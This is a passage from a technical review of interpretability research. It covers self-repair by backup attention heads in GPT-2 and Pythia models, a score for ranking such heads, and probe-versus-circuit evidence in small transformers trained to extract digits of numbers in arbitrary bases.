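In the redundant example, removing the second signal has no effect at first but lowers the margin by 2 after the first is gone. An irrelevant component has no effect either time. The method measures an effect by the change $v_i$ in every token's logit, weighted by the token's original probability $p_i$:

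$$\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

Subtracting the average $\bar v$ removes any shift that raises all logits equally, since such a shift would not change the probabilities. Computing the score requires no answer labels or gradients, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

In GPT-2 small, the ranking identified the eight known backup heads among 141 candidates with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Ranking by the effect after ablation, without subtracting the earlier effect, reached 0.758. The result also depends on the choice of main components. When Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of three heads, matched for damage, change in output and depth, the AUROC fell to 0.40.

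They then froze the eight top-ranked heads at their ordinary outputs after ablating the name movers. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, which confirms that the selected heads contribute to the repair. Freezing the documented backups lowered the margin by only 0.57, so the two sets are not interchangeable.

Ablating the selected heads along with the name movers had moderate side effects. The next-token distribution on unrelated text diverged by 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the documented backups and 0.24 for random heads. The resulting margin still differed by 0.99 from the one produced by ablating the documented backups, only somewhat less than the difference of 1.24 with random heads.

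The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. The scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. These experiments also applied the method to whole attention heads. The equivalent test for a sentiment direction would be to ablate it and look for other directions or features whose effects grow.

A simpler check is to remove the circuit that the first search found and then search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in four models, for the circuit that tells living things from objects. The second search finds almost nothing that reproduces the behaviour. According to the paper, a backup circuit could still exist if it involves many more connections or can only be found with a different search objective.

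### Repair in small and large models

The same damage can produce a null result in one model and a clear effect in another. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the name task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name and split the result into parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose, and $H$ is the fall in the margin. Copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit of the predicted name, and $R$ is the contribution regained because they lower it less. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

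When the lost contribution was 0.5 logits, the smallest model regained about 0.55, so its margin rose slightly, while the largest regained only about 0.12. Much of the difference came from copy suppression, which ordinarily lowers the margin by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. The smallest model therefore has more opposition that can be released, as in Ahmad and colleagues' account. But in GPT-2 XL, when at least twenty heads were missing, the other components restored at least twice as much as the release of copy suppression did. Some of those components may also be counterweights, since $B$ doesn't separate reduced opposition from new support.

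In a test with larger losses, some heads in the 1-billion-parameter model directly contributed 0.80 logits, but ablating them *raised* the margin by 0.23. The ablation alone would suggest that these heads hinder the answer.

When Gupta and colleagues froze the most responsive heads at their ordinary outputs, the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88 in the 12-billion-parameter model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, they also froze the copy-suppression heads, and the loss rose from 0.48 to 1.77, about twice the 0.89 that the ablated heads had directly contributed. Freezing evidently did more than prevent repair, so the increase isn't an exact measure of compensation.

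Reducing the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit precision gave a similar pattern. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose, though not steadily, from 0.55 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest. These results are a reason not to assume that a null result in a small model carries over to a large one. But they come from one task with templated prompts, and the compression left the copy-suppression heads unchanged, so the results do not show that larger models do less repair in every kind of classification.

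### Stages in the probes, separate routes in the model

Distributed information can also make a model appear to compute an answer in stages when it does not. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers from scratch to find a digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. For the digit at position $D$, counting from zero on the right, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

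With $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. Three ten-layer models averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of number and base.

The probe results seemed consistent with the order of computation the formula suggests, which is $B^D$, then the quotient, then the remainder, but some of the intermediate quantities were almost as decodable before training. At the token for $D$, a linear probe predicted $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 at layer 0 and the rounded quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96 at layer 2. A probe at an output position predicted the answer with an $R^2$ of 0.94 at layer 9.

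Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the token for $D$. They replaced the information that attention collects from that token at every layer with values from another prompt. This changed 99.84% of the answers to the other prompt's answer when that prompt had a different $D$, but none when it had a different $N$ or $B$. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so the output positions do not seem to rely on the quotient at that token.

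Redundancy could explain the null results for $N$ and $B$, because the output positions can also read each number from its own tokens. But a search for a smaller circuit makes this less likely. The circuit it found kept about a fifth of the attention connections and still achieved 93.40% accuracy. In that circuit, information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ reaches the output positions by mostly separate routes and combines there. The model can therefore solve most problems without first forming the quotient at the token for $D$.

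The information about $D$ is spread over layers. Replacing it at layer 1 alone produced the other prompt's answer in 67.63% of cases, compared with 99.84% when it was replaced at all layers. Blocking attention to the token for $D$ lowered accuracy by 27 points in the first two layers and by 9 points in the other eight. Blocking it in all layers lowered accuracy by 68 points, nearly twice the sum, so the early and late layers partly substitute for each other.

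The experiments do not show how the output positions combine the three numbers, and the models may still compute a quotient there. The models are also much smaller than a general language model and perform only this task.
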